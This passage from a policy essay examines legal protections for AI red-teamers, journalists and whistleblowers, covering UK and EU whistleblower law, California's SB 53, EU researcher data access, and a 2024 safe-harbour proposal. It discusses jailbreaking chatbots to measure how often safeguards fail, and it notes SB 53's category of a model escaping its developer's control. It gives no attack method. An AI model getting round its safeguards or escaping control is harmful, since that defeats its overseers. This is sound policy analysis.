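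Criminal law is even stricter. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Larry Matthews, a radio journalist who had traded sexual images of children online and claimed to be researching a story. The same argument would probably fail for a reporter who got an image generator to produce illegal images.

In Europe, the dieting test looks like the hidden-camera case. The reporter lied about their age, but the subject matters to the public and nobody was hurt. A reporter who had the model write malware and then ran it on a stranger's network would be closer to the Swedish pistol case. The accuracy requirement would also affect how the reporter wrote the story. If the chatbot gave dangerous advice in two conversations out of fifty, an article that quoted only those two and left out the total could mislead readers even though every quotation was genuine.

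An AI company could exempt journalists from its ban on unsolicited safety testing, but it would then have to decide who is a journalist, and so choose who may investigate it. It could avoid that by applying the same limits on conduct to everyone who tests its models.

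## Whistleblower laws

The employee who told the reporter about the dieting chatbot took a bigger risk than the reporter, because the company could fire the employee as well as sue. A shield law may let the reporter keep the employee's name secret, but it doesn't protect the employee once the company works out who the source was. Whistleblower laws address this by forbidding employers to punish workers who report wrongdoing or danger.

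British courts examined whistleblowers' motives directly from 1999 until 2013, then largely stopped. Most newer laws, including those for AI companies, require workers to have good reason to believe what they report, whatever their motive.

### How Britain tested motive, and why it stopped

Under the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, British workers could report crimes, dangers to health and several other kinds of wrongdoing without losing their jobs. They had to make nearly all such reports "in good faith", whether to their employer, a regulator or a newspaper. The Act did not define the phrase, and the courts interpreted it to require more than honesty.

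The leading case involved Mrs Street, an administrator at the Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre. She accused her manager of fraud through a secret account and of making trips abroad in working time, according to *Blowing the whistle* by Thompsons, a law firm that acts for trade unions. She took the allegations to the borough council. Personnel Today's *This week’s case round-up* reported that an investigation cleared the manager and attributed the allegations to "mischief-making". The centre dismissed Mrs Street in January 2001.

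In *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers’ Centre* (2004), the Court of Appeal upheld an employment tribunal's decision against Street. The tribunal had found that her main motive was antagonism towards a manager. Brightmine's *Public interest disclosure* notes that she believed her allegations and had not made them for personal gain. The Court of Appeal held that a worker with mixed motives fails only if an ulterior motive is predominant. Even so, two colleagues could send a regulator the same letter with the same evidence, and one could lose legal protection for acting mainly out of antagonism towards a manager.

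Five months later, the Shipman Inquiry recommended dropping the good-faith requirement. It was investigating how Harold Shipman, a family doctor in northern England, had killed about 250 patients over more than 20 years before anyone stopped him. Its chair, Dame Janet Smith, argued that a report can serve the public even if the person making it is not entirely altruistic. For example, a rival doctor who loathed Shipman would still have saved lives by reporting how many of his patients were dying.

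Under the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013*, a whistleblower's claim no longer fails because the worker lacked good faith, according to the Act's official notes. The tribunal considers good faith only when it sets compensation, which it may reduce by up to 25 per cent if the worker lacked it. A spiteful worker who would otherwise receive £40,000 would therefore still get at least £30,000.

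The same Act added a different condition, which concerns what the report is about. The worker must reasonably believe that the report is in the public interest. In *Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed* (2017), the Court of Appeal held that the public interest need not be the worker's main motive. The worker, an estate agent, had complained about accounts that reduced the commission of about 100 managers, including his own. The law still tests motive in one narrow way, since workers who go to the press usually lose protection if they do it for personal gain.

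### Reasonable grounds in the EU

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 goes further than the British reform. It protects workers who had reasonable grounds to believe, when they reported, that their report was true and concerned a breach of the EU laws it lists. The preamble states that their motives "should be irrelevant". Workers stay protected if they make an honest mistake, and they can report a reasonable suspicion without proof, but not an unsubstantiated rumour.

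The directive deals with malicious reports separately, by requiring member states to penalise people who knowingly report false information and to provide for compensation to anyone it harms. A court still has to judge the person's state of mind, but there is usually better evidence of what someone knew than of why they reported. Investigators can find out which documents the worker had read, whether the worker checked them, and whether the worker told a colleague something different.

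Workers can choose between reporting to the employer and reporting to a public authority. They can usually go public only if nobody takes appropriate action within a set time, in most cases three months, which is similar to Project Zero's 90-day deadline. They can go public immediately if the public is in imminent danger, or if an authority seems likely to ignore the report or might be colluding with the wrongdoer.

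If the employer then punishes the worker, a court must presume that it was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. The directive does not excuse a separate crime committed to get the information, so an employee who hacks into a colleague's files can still face prosecution.

### Why the European Court of Human Rights still weighs motive

The European Court of Human Rights has kept good faith as one of its six criteria for protecting whistleblowers, which come from *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). Iacob Guja, head of press at the prosecutor general's office, gave a newspaper two letters that suggested politicians were interfering in a case against police officers. The office dismissed him, and the court found that the dismissal violated his freedom of expression.

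In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights restated the six criteria for protecting whistleblowers: whether the worker had another channel, how much the information mattered to the public, whether it was authentic, how much harm the disclosure did, whether the worker acted in good faith, and how severe the punishment was. No criterion has priority over the others. A worker who acts out of a grudge or for money has a weaker claim to protection, but does not automatically lose.

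Raphaël Halet worked for the accountancy firm PwC in Luxembourg. After a colleague leaked papers to a journalist that showed how the country taxed multinational companies, Halet gave the same journalist fourteen tax returns and two covering letters. Luxembourg's appeal court accepted that he had acted in good faith but convicted him because it thought the documents added little to the debate and the harm to PwC outweighed their value. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights disagreed by 12 votes to five, according to De Bandt, a Belgian law firm. It held that new evidence can matter in a debate already under way, and that taxpayers can understand a tax return more easily than a complex tax agreement.

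The European Court of Human Rights judges a worker's good faith from their conduct and disclosure, which a court can check from the documents, rather than by trying to work out what they were thinking. Signs of bad faith include a gratuitous personal attack in the disclosure, or a decision to go straight to the media without trying anyone else first.

The European Court of Human Rights also expects workers to check their facts. In *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021), a hospital doctor had told prosecutors that a superior was killing patients. The court had no reason to doubt his motives, but it upheld his dismissal because he had not looked at the paper files, which would have shown that his suspicion was wrong. Poor checking is a better reason to rule against a whistleblower than motive, because a more careful person could have avoided the mistake. Street lost because of her motive under the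 British rule at the time, even though she believed her allegations.

The court may have kept the motive test because many of its cases involve leaks to the press. A regulator can investigate a spiteful report before it hurts anyone, but a newspaper story may cause harm as soon as it is published.

### What the American AI laws protect

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the largest AI models. Under the text published by FindLaw, a covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the company has broken the state's frontier AI law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk. The law does not mention the employee's motive.

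The definitions, also on FindLaw, narrow this considerably. A covered employee is someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in losses from a single incident in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

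LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from a legal research group, objects that employees cannot easily calculate whether a danger is large enough to qualify for protection. If a model threatened to kill hundreds of people in separate incidents, the danger might not count. But the law also helps employees outside the safety team. California already protected any employee who reported a legal violation to a government agency, and that protection now covers violations of the new duties SB 53 created. For example, an engineer is now protected when reporting to an agency that a large developer has published misleading claims about its safety measures.

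A covered employee can report a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate. Journalists and outside researchers are not on the list. These provisions would therefore not help the employee who contacted the reporter about extreme dieting, however good their evidence. Extreme dieting is also not the kind of danger the provisions cover, and the person may not have been a covered employee.

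Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal channel. To use it, an employee only has to believe "in good faith" that there is a danger or a violation. The phrase seems to mean an honest belief here, which is an easier standard to meet than reasonable cause. In Britain, by contrast, workers with reasonable beliefs could still fail the good faith test. LawAI points out that, under California's wording, someone with an honest but poorly supported worry can properly use the channel and then have no claim under the new provisions if the company identifies and punishes them.

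The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies most of this. It uses the same definition of a covered employee and the same "reasonable cause" standard, and adds the state's emergency management agency to the permitted recipients of reports. But it gives individuals no right to sue and lists no fine for retaliation. An employee would probably have to sue under the state's general whistleblower law, which the Act amends to protect people who report violations "in good faith". Such cases could therefore depend on good faith, even though the AI law seems to settle them by reasonable cause.

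Illinois's general law may also be the more useful one. It covers any employee who believes in good faith that a practice poses a substantial and specific danger, with no minimum number of victims. Employee reports under the new Act may not be exempt from public records requests. The Act exempts reports that come under its section 30, but its whistleblower rules are in section 20, which looks like a drafting mistake.

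New York has no equivalent for AI companies. Its RAISE Act originally had a section on employees' rights, but legislators removed it in an earlier amendment, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) dates the removal to this year's rewrite, but the version passed in 2025 already lacked the section, as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows.

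### The federal bill and the EU's AI Office

Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* reported that campaigners also want a federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect people who reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. It has no threshold of 50 casualties and includes independent contractors. The bill went to committee and had not passed either chamber by the end of 2025.

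The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the largest AI models, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. People can use it to send evidence of breaches of the EU's AI Act anonymously and answer follow-up questions through an encrypted inbox. The EU's whistleblower directive gives people who report to EU bodies the same protection as those who report to national authorities, but for breaches of the AI Act that protection was due to begin only in August 2026. Before then, the directive protected people who used the channel only if the breach also fell under an older law, such as one on product safety.

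| Rule | What the worker must show | Effect of a bad motive | Contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain before 2013 | Reasonable belief and good faith | No protection | Many, if they did the work personally |
| Britain since 2013 | Reasonable belief, including that the report is in the public interest | Up to 25 per cent less compensation | Many, if they do the work personally |
| EU directive | Reasonable grounds to believe the report is true | None | Included |
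| European Court of Human Rights | Careful checking, as far as circumstances allow | Counts against the worker, alongside five other criteria | Depends on the actual working relationship |
| California's SB 53 | Reasonable cause to believe | None in the text | Left out |
| Illinois's AI law | Reasonable cause, or good faith under the general law | Unclear under the general law | Left out of the AI provisions |

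### Contractors and outside testers

SB 53 does not cover contractors, whom AI companies often hire to red-team their models, so it leaves out many of the people most likely to find a dangerous flaw. LawAI notes that outside evaluators have no protection for making a report or helping a government investigation. A contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period could argue in court that they are an employee, but an evaluation firm with several clients could not plausibly do so.

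A freelance tester may be better off in New York, even without special rules for AI. CNYBJ reported that the state's general whistleblower law covers independent contractors and requires only that they "reasonably believe" there is a violation or a danger. According to LawAI, the law applies to a significant danger to even one person.

The EU directive is broader still. It covers freelancers, subcontractors' staff, volunteers, former workers and job applicants. It also forbids retaliation against a firm that the whistleblower owns or works for. Suppose a developer hires a small evaluation company, and one of its testers tells the AI Office that the developer has concealed a serious incident in breach of the AI Act. If the developer then cancelled the contract, a court would have to presume retaliation. In California, the developer could cancel the contract without breaking SB 53.

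None of these laws is much use to an amateur who tests a chatbot through an ordinary account. According to the directive's preamble, "citizen bystanders" do not need protection because they do not depend on the organisation for their living. This reasoning fits AI testers less well than it fits a passer-by who sees a factory polluting a river, because testers depend on the company for access to the model, which the company can cut off.

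A university researcher who loses an account after reporting a breach could try to argue that the directive protects them. It covers information about an organisation that someone deals with through their work, and its examples of retaliation include cancelling a contract for services. The claim would be ambitious, since the directive mainly concerns people whom the organisation can harm economically. An American amateur would have even less to rely on, because state AI laws also lack a safe harbour for researchers.

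### How workers and employers abuse the tests

Workers can use a report as leverage. For example, an engineer who expects to lose their job might report a minor breach so that the dismissal looks like retaliation. The company's best defence is to show that the trouble started before the report, such as by producing a written warning from March when the engineer reported the breach in May. But the standard of proof is high. Once a California employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company needs "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished the employee anyway.

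Threats are harder to classify. In security research, a threat to publish a flaw is a typical sign of extortion, but Illinois's general whistleblower law protects employees who threaten to report their employer to the government, as well as those who actually report. An employee who warns a manager that they will call the regulator unless the company fixes a problem gives the company a chance to fix it. An employee who demands money to stay silent is using the threat for a different purpose, and the whistleblower law does not make that demand legitimate.

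Reliable figures on false reports are scarce. Investigators often fail to confirm a report because the evidence is gone or the worker saw only part of what happened, so an unconfirmed report is not necessarily malicious. Under the EU directive, member states that collect the figures centrally report the number of reports and the results of investigations, but not the number of people who knowingly lied. There is better evidence that a few people can overload a reporting channel. In the year to September 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission received nearly 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people.

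Employers abuse good-faith tests mainly by attacking the worker. Under the old British rule, an employer could win by proving that a worker had acted out of spite, even if the worker's report was accurate. Employers had plenty of material for this, because they held the worker's emails and appraisals, and most workers have fallen out with their employer by the time they reach a tribunal. A cautious lawyer might have advised anyone with a known grudge to stay quiet.

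The newer laws leave employers less room for this, though they can still argue that the worker's belief was unreasonable or that they dismissed the worker for another reason. Courts now have to examine the employer's motive instead of the worker's. The laws make that easier by presuming retaliation or holding the employer to a high standard of proof, so the employer, which has most of the records, must explain the dismissal.

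Employers can also use contracts to prevent reports. In 2024 OpenAI abandoned exit agreements under which former staff who criticised the company could lose their shares. SB 53 now bans contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. But California's labour commissioner can fine an employer at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, a maximum that LawAI calls "meagre", so a large developer has more to fear from a lawsuit by the employee.

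### When motive might still matter

There is a reasonable case for keeping some test of motive. Employees owe their employer a duty of loyalty, and arguably only a public-spirited purpose justifies breaking it. A person with a grudge may also leave out facts that help the accused, or time a true report to do the most damage. The manager in the Street case had to go through an investigation before being cleared. *Overview of whistleblower protection* records that the UN Convention against Corruption still refers to people who report "in good faith and on reasonable grounds".

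These points justify checking a report carefully, but they are a weak reason to let an employer punish someone for making it. If a model can help someone build a weapon, the danger is the same whether the engineer who reports it is worried about the public or angry about a missed promotion. The rule against knowingly false reports already covers liars, so a motive test mostly catches people who are telling the truth for bad reasons. US securities law even relies on self-interest, paying whistleblowers a share of large penalties.

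Britain's reduction in compensation of up to 25 per cent is a tolerable compromise, because a spiteful worker with a true report can still win. But the employer has a financial reason to search for evidence of spite, and the worker has to sit through an argument about their motives.

Publication needs stricter conditions than a report to a regulator, because no official checks the material first. The content matters more than the motive, since a working jailbreak is just as useful to an attacker when a well-meaning employee posts it. The EU directive limits this risk by protecting workers only for disclosures they had reasonable grounds to think were necessary to reveal the breach. An employee could probably justify publishing test results that show a safeguard fails, but would struggle to justify including the exact prompts that defeat it.

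Investigators can usually check what a whistleblower reports, so they do not need to trust the person who reported it. The case for considering motive is stronger when a company is deciding what someone may do next, such as whether a tester may use a less restricted model, because there is no finished work to check.

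## Access to platform data for researchers

Social media companies have to decide in advance which outsiders may study their users' data. Facebook wrongly let an academic collect data on tens of millions of people for a political consultancy, and in 2021 it wrongly shut out university researchers whose volunteers had agreed to take part. The European Union has since put national regulators in charge of deciding who may see the largest platforms' internal data, but as of September 2026 they had apparently not approved anyone.

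### Aleksandr Kogan and Cambridge Analytica

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at Cambridge University, ran a personality quiz on Facebook through his own company, Global Science Research. About 270,000 people installed the app. At the time, Facebook let apps collect information about users' friends, so Kogan's company also received names, birthdays, locations and "likes" from people who had never seen the quiz. Facebook later estimated that the data covered up to 87 million people. Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked for American political campaigns, paid costs of roughly $800,000, and Kogan supplied it with personality scores for American voters.

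Facebook forbade developers to sell or pass on this data but did little to enforce the rule. It automatically checked that each app had terms and conditions, but its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, admitted to a British parliamentary committee in 2018 that staff had not read all of them. In his app's terms, Kogan claimed a right to sell the data.

In 2014 Facebook's reviewers, working under stricter new rules, refused the app wider permissions, but the app kept its old ones for about another year. After the *Guardian* exposed the transfer in December 2015, Facebook removed the app and accepted written assurances that the people involved had deleted the data, but did not verify them. In March 2018 reporters found evidence that copies still existed.

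Checking Kogan's employer would not have helped, because he really was an academic. Facebook staff had given him statistics on friendships and written a paper with him. But when he applied in 2015 to use the quiz data in research at his university, an ethics committee there refused because it had doubts about consent.

Kogan said that many developers had done the same and that Facebook was using him as a scapegoat. He had a point, since Facebook had offered friends' data to developers in general. But according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), his app also showed quiz takers a false promise that it would not collect their names.

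### The Ad Observatory

In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle an FTC case over its handling of users' data, and accepted an order to better protect users' privacy. In 2021 it cited that order when it closed the accounts of researchers at New York University.

The researchers Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy ran the Ad Observatory, a project on political advertising. By 2021, about 16,000 volunteers had installed its browser extension, which copied the ads Facebook showed them and Facebook's stated reasons for showing each one. Facebook's public archive of political ads left out much of this targeting information, so the volunteers' data was one of the few ways to find out whom advertisers were trying to reach.

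Facebook told the team to stop in October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election. On 3 August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to its research tools. Facebook said the extension collected data about people who had not installed it or consented. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose names already appeared on the ads. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about friends.

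The privacy concern had some basis. Kogan, too, had consent only from the people who installed his app, and Facebook could not be sure that a later version of the extension would behave like the one Mozilla had reviewed. But someone who pays to show an ad to strangers has a much weaker claim to privacy than a quiz taker's friend. Facebook also had an interest in the outcome. Edelson said Facebook closed the accounts hours after she told the company she was studying misinformation about the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

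Two days after the closures, Samuel Levine, acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Levine said the privacy order did not prevent exceptions for "good-faith research in the public interest", and complained that Facebook had broken a promise to warn the agency in advance. Facebook had by then conceded that the order did not require it to close the accounts. Levine did not order Facebook to reopen them.

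### The conditions in Article 40

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as "very large" because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

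Researchers can get platform data in two ways. "Vetted researchers" can request data that a company keeps to itself, such as records of what its recommendation system showed people. A looser test applies to publicly accessible data, such as public posts. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists seven conditions for vetted researchers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of the evidence for most of them, and *Researchers’ access to data, pursuant to Article 40*, from the Romanian communications regulator ANCOM, identifies which ones also apply to public data.

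| Condition for vetted researchers | What an applicant can show | Also applies to public data? |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation with a research organisation | An employment contract or another legal tie | No |
| Independence from commercial interests | A declaration | Yes |
| Disclosed funding | Who is paying, how much and for how long | Yes |
| Data security and confidentiality | The planned safeguards, and a letter from the organisation confirming that it can provide them | Yes |
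| Necessity and proportionality | Why the study needs this data for this period, and why other sources will not do | Yes |
| Purpose | A plan to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them | Yes, for research on the risks |
| Free publication | A commitment to publish the results free of charge within a reasonable time | No |

Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, minors or public health. A research organisation is usually a university or a non-profit institute, although the Act's preamble also mentions civil society groups that do scientific research for a public-interest mission. Researchers do not have to be based in Europe, so the New York team could apply to study risks in the EU.

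The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides who becomes a vetted researcher. For most of the large platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers elsewhere in the EU can apply through their own national regulator, which gives an initial assessment, but the Irish regulator makes the final decision.

For public data, researchers apply directly to the platform, and they can belong to a non-profit group instead of a university. This looser test suits campaigners and independent investigators, but the company decides who passes, as Facebook did with the Ad Observatory. The Commission can punish a company that wrongly refuses access, but usually long after the research was due to start.

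### The procedure and the first applications

Researchers have been able to apply for internal data since late October 2025, when the Commission's delegated act setting out the detailed rules came into force. Each platform must publish a catalogue of the data it holds, though researchers may ask for data that isn't in it. They apply through an online portal. The regulator checks the evidence, can consult independent experts, and decides how the researchers will get access.

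Sometimes the platform can send researchers the data. If the data is sensitive, the regulator can require a secure processing environment, where researchers run their analysis on a system that the platform or a third party controls, without receiving a copy from the platform.

If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" and publishes a summary. The platform may ask to change the request only if it does not have the data, or if access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. According to the European Commission, commercial considerations can justify a safer form of access but not an automatic refusal. The platform can also ask for mediation, which does not bind the regulator. The law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* notes that the regulator can end access if it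 later finds that the researcher no longer meets the conditions.

Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Demand is probably higher, since 116 researchers had answered a Coimisiún na Meán survey about data access the year before. In May, a Commission official said that nobody had yet obtained data through these applications, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026).

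Regulators had still not approved any applications by mid-September, according to Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute that advises applicants. Bruns (2026) summarised her talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Earlier that month, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries that appear above search results. But AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes only a request for access, so Weller's account is probably right.

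There seems to be no public total for refusals, but *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) gives a rejected team's detailed account of its own case. The team had requested TikTok data on the 2024 Romanian presidential election, in which paid influencers and live streams seemed to have given some candidates an unfair boost. The Commission was already investigating TikTok over election risks. The applicants were two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, and two of them had taken part in a pilot for the procedure.

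The applicants applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, because it failed five of the seven conditions. The regulator did not accept that the applicants had proved their status as researchers, because their documents were not in English or Irish, the only languages in which it assesses applications. It also wanted more information on their independence from commercial interests, their data security, their reasons for needing the data, and how they would publish without exposing personal information.

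Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They treated the application like a bid for research funding when it was a legal procedure, and they applied before the regulators had published much of their guidance. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. This is sensible for a large university, but a small institute may not have those people. Researchers who want to compare platforms also have to apply separately for each one.

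The refusal may have been correct under the rules, but nobody appears to have doubted the team's honesty, and an applicant with worse motives and a good legal department might have submitted better paperwork.

The delay also matters because four months is longer than most election campaigns. *Regulating pressing systemic risks* (Halil, Kollnig and Tamò-Larrieux, 2025) examined data access requests in 2024, before the detailed rules existed, and found the pace arguably too slow for the urgency of the risks. If regulators really have approved nobody, there is no evidence yet on how well the conditions catch dishonest applicants like Kogan.

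### The fine against X and the lawsuits against researchers

The Commission has done more to enforce access to public data. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the Digital Services Act (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). It found that X had obstructed researchers, used misleading blue checkmarks, and kept a poor archive of ads.

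X set narrow eligibility rules, took too long over applications, limited how much data researchers could get and blocked scraping (collecting data automatically from web pages). Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* explains that a platform may not use high prices to restrict research, reject people because of their affiliation or location, or ban scraping by contract. The last point could matter for AI because it means a company's terms of service cannot always override a researcher's legal right to public data.

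X had 90 working days to fix problems with researcher access and its ad archive, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. In October 2025, the Commission had also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made public data too hard to get. It accepted binding commitments from AliExpress, a Chinese shopping site.

In July 2023 X also sued one of its critics, a non-profit group called the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in California. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp.’s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*, the group had scraped posts for research that criticised X for leaving up what the group considered disinformation, and X said the scraping broke its terms of service. X accused the group of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers.

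Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's suit against the non-profit CCDH in March 2024, writing that the "case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (Kolodny, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*). X wanted compensation for lost advertising, but the advertisers had left because of what the group published, and the scraping itself had done little damage. The ruling therefore does not create a general right to scrape. A platform that could show a researcher's software had overloaded its servers would have a stronger case. X appealed, and the status of the appeal is unclear.

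A second group of lawsuits raises a question about testing methods. In November 2023 Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog, published screenshots of big companies' ads next to pro-Nazi posts on X. X did not deny that the ads had appeared there, but complained that Media Matters had used an account that followed only extremists and large brands, then refreshed the page until the combinations turned up. People who look for jailbreaks work in much the same way. This method is a legitimate way to show that a failure is possible if testers also publish how many attempts they made, as the reporter with the dieting chatbot did.

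X sued Media Matters in several countries. *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules* (Varona, 2025) reports that in December 2025 a US appeals court lifted an order that had blocked the Irish case, because Media Matters had waited too long to try to move the dispute to California. The court did not decide whether Media Matters' article was defamatory. A small research group may find it hard to pay for lawyers in more than one country, even if it expects to win.

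### Which conditions would have stopped Kogan

Kogan would have passed the affiliation test if he had applied as a Cambridge academic. His company would have failed it, but he could have left the company out of the application.

An honest application from Kogan would have failed the independence and funding conditions, because a political consultancy was paying for the data. Lying about independence is easy, since a declaration can be enough to meet that condition. Funding is somewhat harder to hide, because an applicant has to name the funder and the amount, and an investigator can later check these against bank records. That would have helped to punish Kogan afterwards, but it might not have stopped him in time.

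The conditions on purpose and necessity would have been harder for him to meet, even if he lied about the money. He would have needed a plausible study of risks in the EU and a reason it required the names and birthdays of millions of Americans. A regulator can judge such a plan without knowing the applicant's motives.

The secure processing environment would have been the most reliable protection. Kogan could have run his analysis, but he would not have received a file of profiles to pass on. He might still have extracted some results, such as a general formula for predicting personality from "likes", unless someone checked what left the system. Free publication would have been the weakest barrier, because a researcher can publish a respectable paper and also sell the data.

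None of these conditions would have applied to Kogan's data collection, because he got the data as an app developer. Facebook ended that kind of access by changing what apps could collect about friends. A strict test for researchers does little good if the same data is available elsewhere with fewer checks. Bruns reports Weller's related point that platforms regularly sold sensitive data to paying customers while arguing that researchers might mishandle it.

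### Whether Article 40 reaches AI chatbots

Article 40 will soon cover at least part of ChatGPT. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the Commission designated it as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and the extra duties apply by January 2027. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation.

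It is less clear whether the designation covers ordinary conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that most people use it this way. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess along with those of search. The Act requires companies to look at related systems, and the same model produces both kinds of answer. But nobody has tested the argument, and OpenAI could reply that the Commission designated a search engine.

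A university psychologist might want to study how often ChatGPT gives teenagers dangerous dieting advice, which is a risk to minors' health that the Act covers. The psychologist could ask for OpenAI's internal figures on flagged conversations, or for access to a sample of those conversations in a secure environment. If the advice came from a web search, the request would have a good chance of falling within Article 40. If it came from an ordinary chat, the regulator would first have to accept the argument about related systems.

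The psychologist would also have to wait. OpenAI's European company is in Ireland, so the application would probably go to the regulator that handles most other applications. At the pace of the TikTok case, an application filed in early January 2027 would get an answer around the end of April, not counting time for any dispute with OpenAI about the data.

The right to public data may be less useful for studying chatbots than for studying social media. Anyone can see a public post on X, but a chatbot writes a separate answer for each user and normally shows it only to that user. Regulators would have to decide whether an answer that any account holder could request counts as publicly accessible. If it does, researchers could argue that OpenAI may not use its terms to stop them from collecting answers automatically.

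Other chatbots fall outside Article 40 unless the Commission designates them or they form part of a service it has already designated. Google's AI Overviews are covered because they appear in Google Search. A model that companies reach only through a programming interface would probably not be covered, however dangerous it was. The EU has a separate code of practice for developers of such models.

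Even for ChatGPT, Article 40 gives researchers a right to data but does not mention jailbreaking. OpenAI could hand over its records at a regulator's request and still close the account of a researcher who tried to get past its safeguards. The records could show how often the safeguards failed across millions of conversations, which no outside tester could measure alone. But they would include only the failures OpenAI had noticed, so a researcher would still have to probe the model to find the rest.

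## Safe harbours written for AI research

Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to measure how often its safeguards fail gets little help from hacking law, press law, whistleblower law or the EU's data access rules. Since 2024, a group of academics, an EU code of practice and a bug bounty company have each set out rules meant for this kind of test. Some of these rules would stop a developer from suing the tester or closing their account. But the only rules that several major developers have signed seem to protect just the testers a developer has already chosen.

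### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues published their proposal in March 2024. The 23 authors were mostly academics but included Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney had repeatedly banned. They compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere on eight points, such as whether each company had a bug bounty, a safe harbour or a way to appeal against a ban. They found that only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for how they enforced their rules, and that only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process. The safe harbours that existed mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to accounts, and left out jailbreaks and harmful content.

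The paper also reports informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues about this work. Many researchers waited to see what others could do safely before they started. They had reason to pick milder subjects, such as text instead of images, and some shared sensitive findings only with close contacts because nobody had told them what they could publish. These discussions are evidence that the fear exists, but they don't measure how common it is. The paper notes that they left out people who had been too worried to start, so the real effect could be larger.

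One of the proposal's two parts is a legal safe harbour, in which the company promises not to sue. The company treats the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes no claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and waives any term of use that would forbid the test. If someone else sues the researcher, the company makes it known that the research was done in good faith.

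Under the technical safe harbour, which deals with account closures, the company makes "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise researchers' accounts, does not restrict research because it may go against the company's interests, and reinstates people it has wrongly banned.

In return, researchers must test only the systems the company has listed, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They must not disrupt systems, destroy data or violate anyone's privacy. If a flaw exposes other people's data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies. Most of these duties come from computer security, and none of them limits how much dangerous text a tester may generate or keep, even though such text is often the main risk in testing a chatbot.

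Longpre and colleagues extended the federal definition of good-faith security research to cover tests for any behaviour a company's usage policy forbids, so testing for hate speech would qualify as well as testing for malware. They wanted protection to depend on what the tester did, as judged afterwards in a review the company did not control. A later review suits lawsuits, which come after the test, but a company may close an account while the test is still going on.

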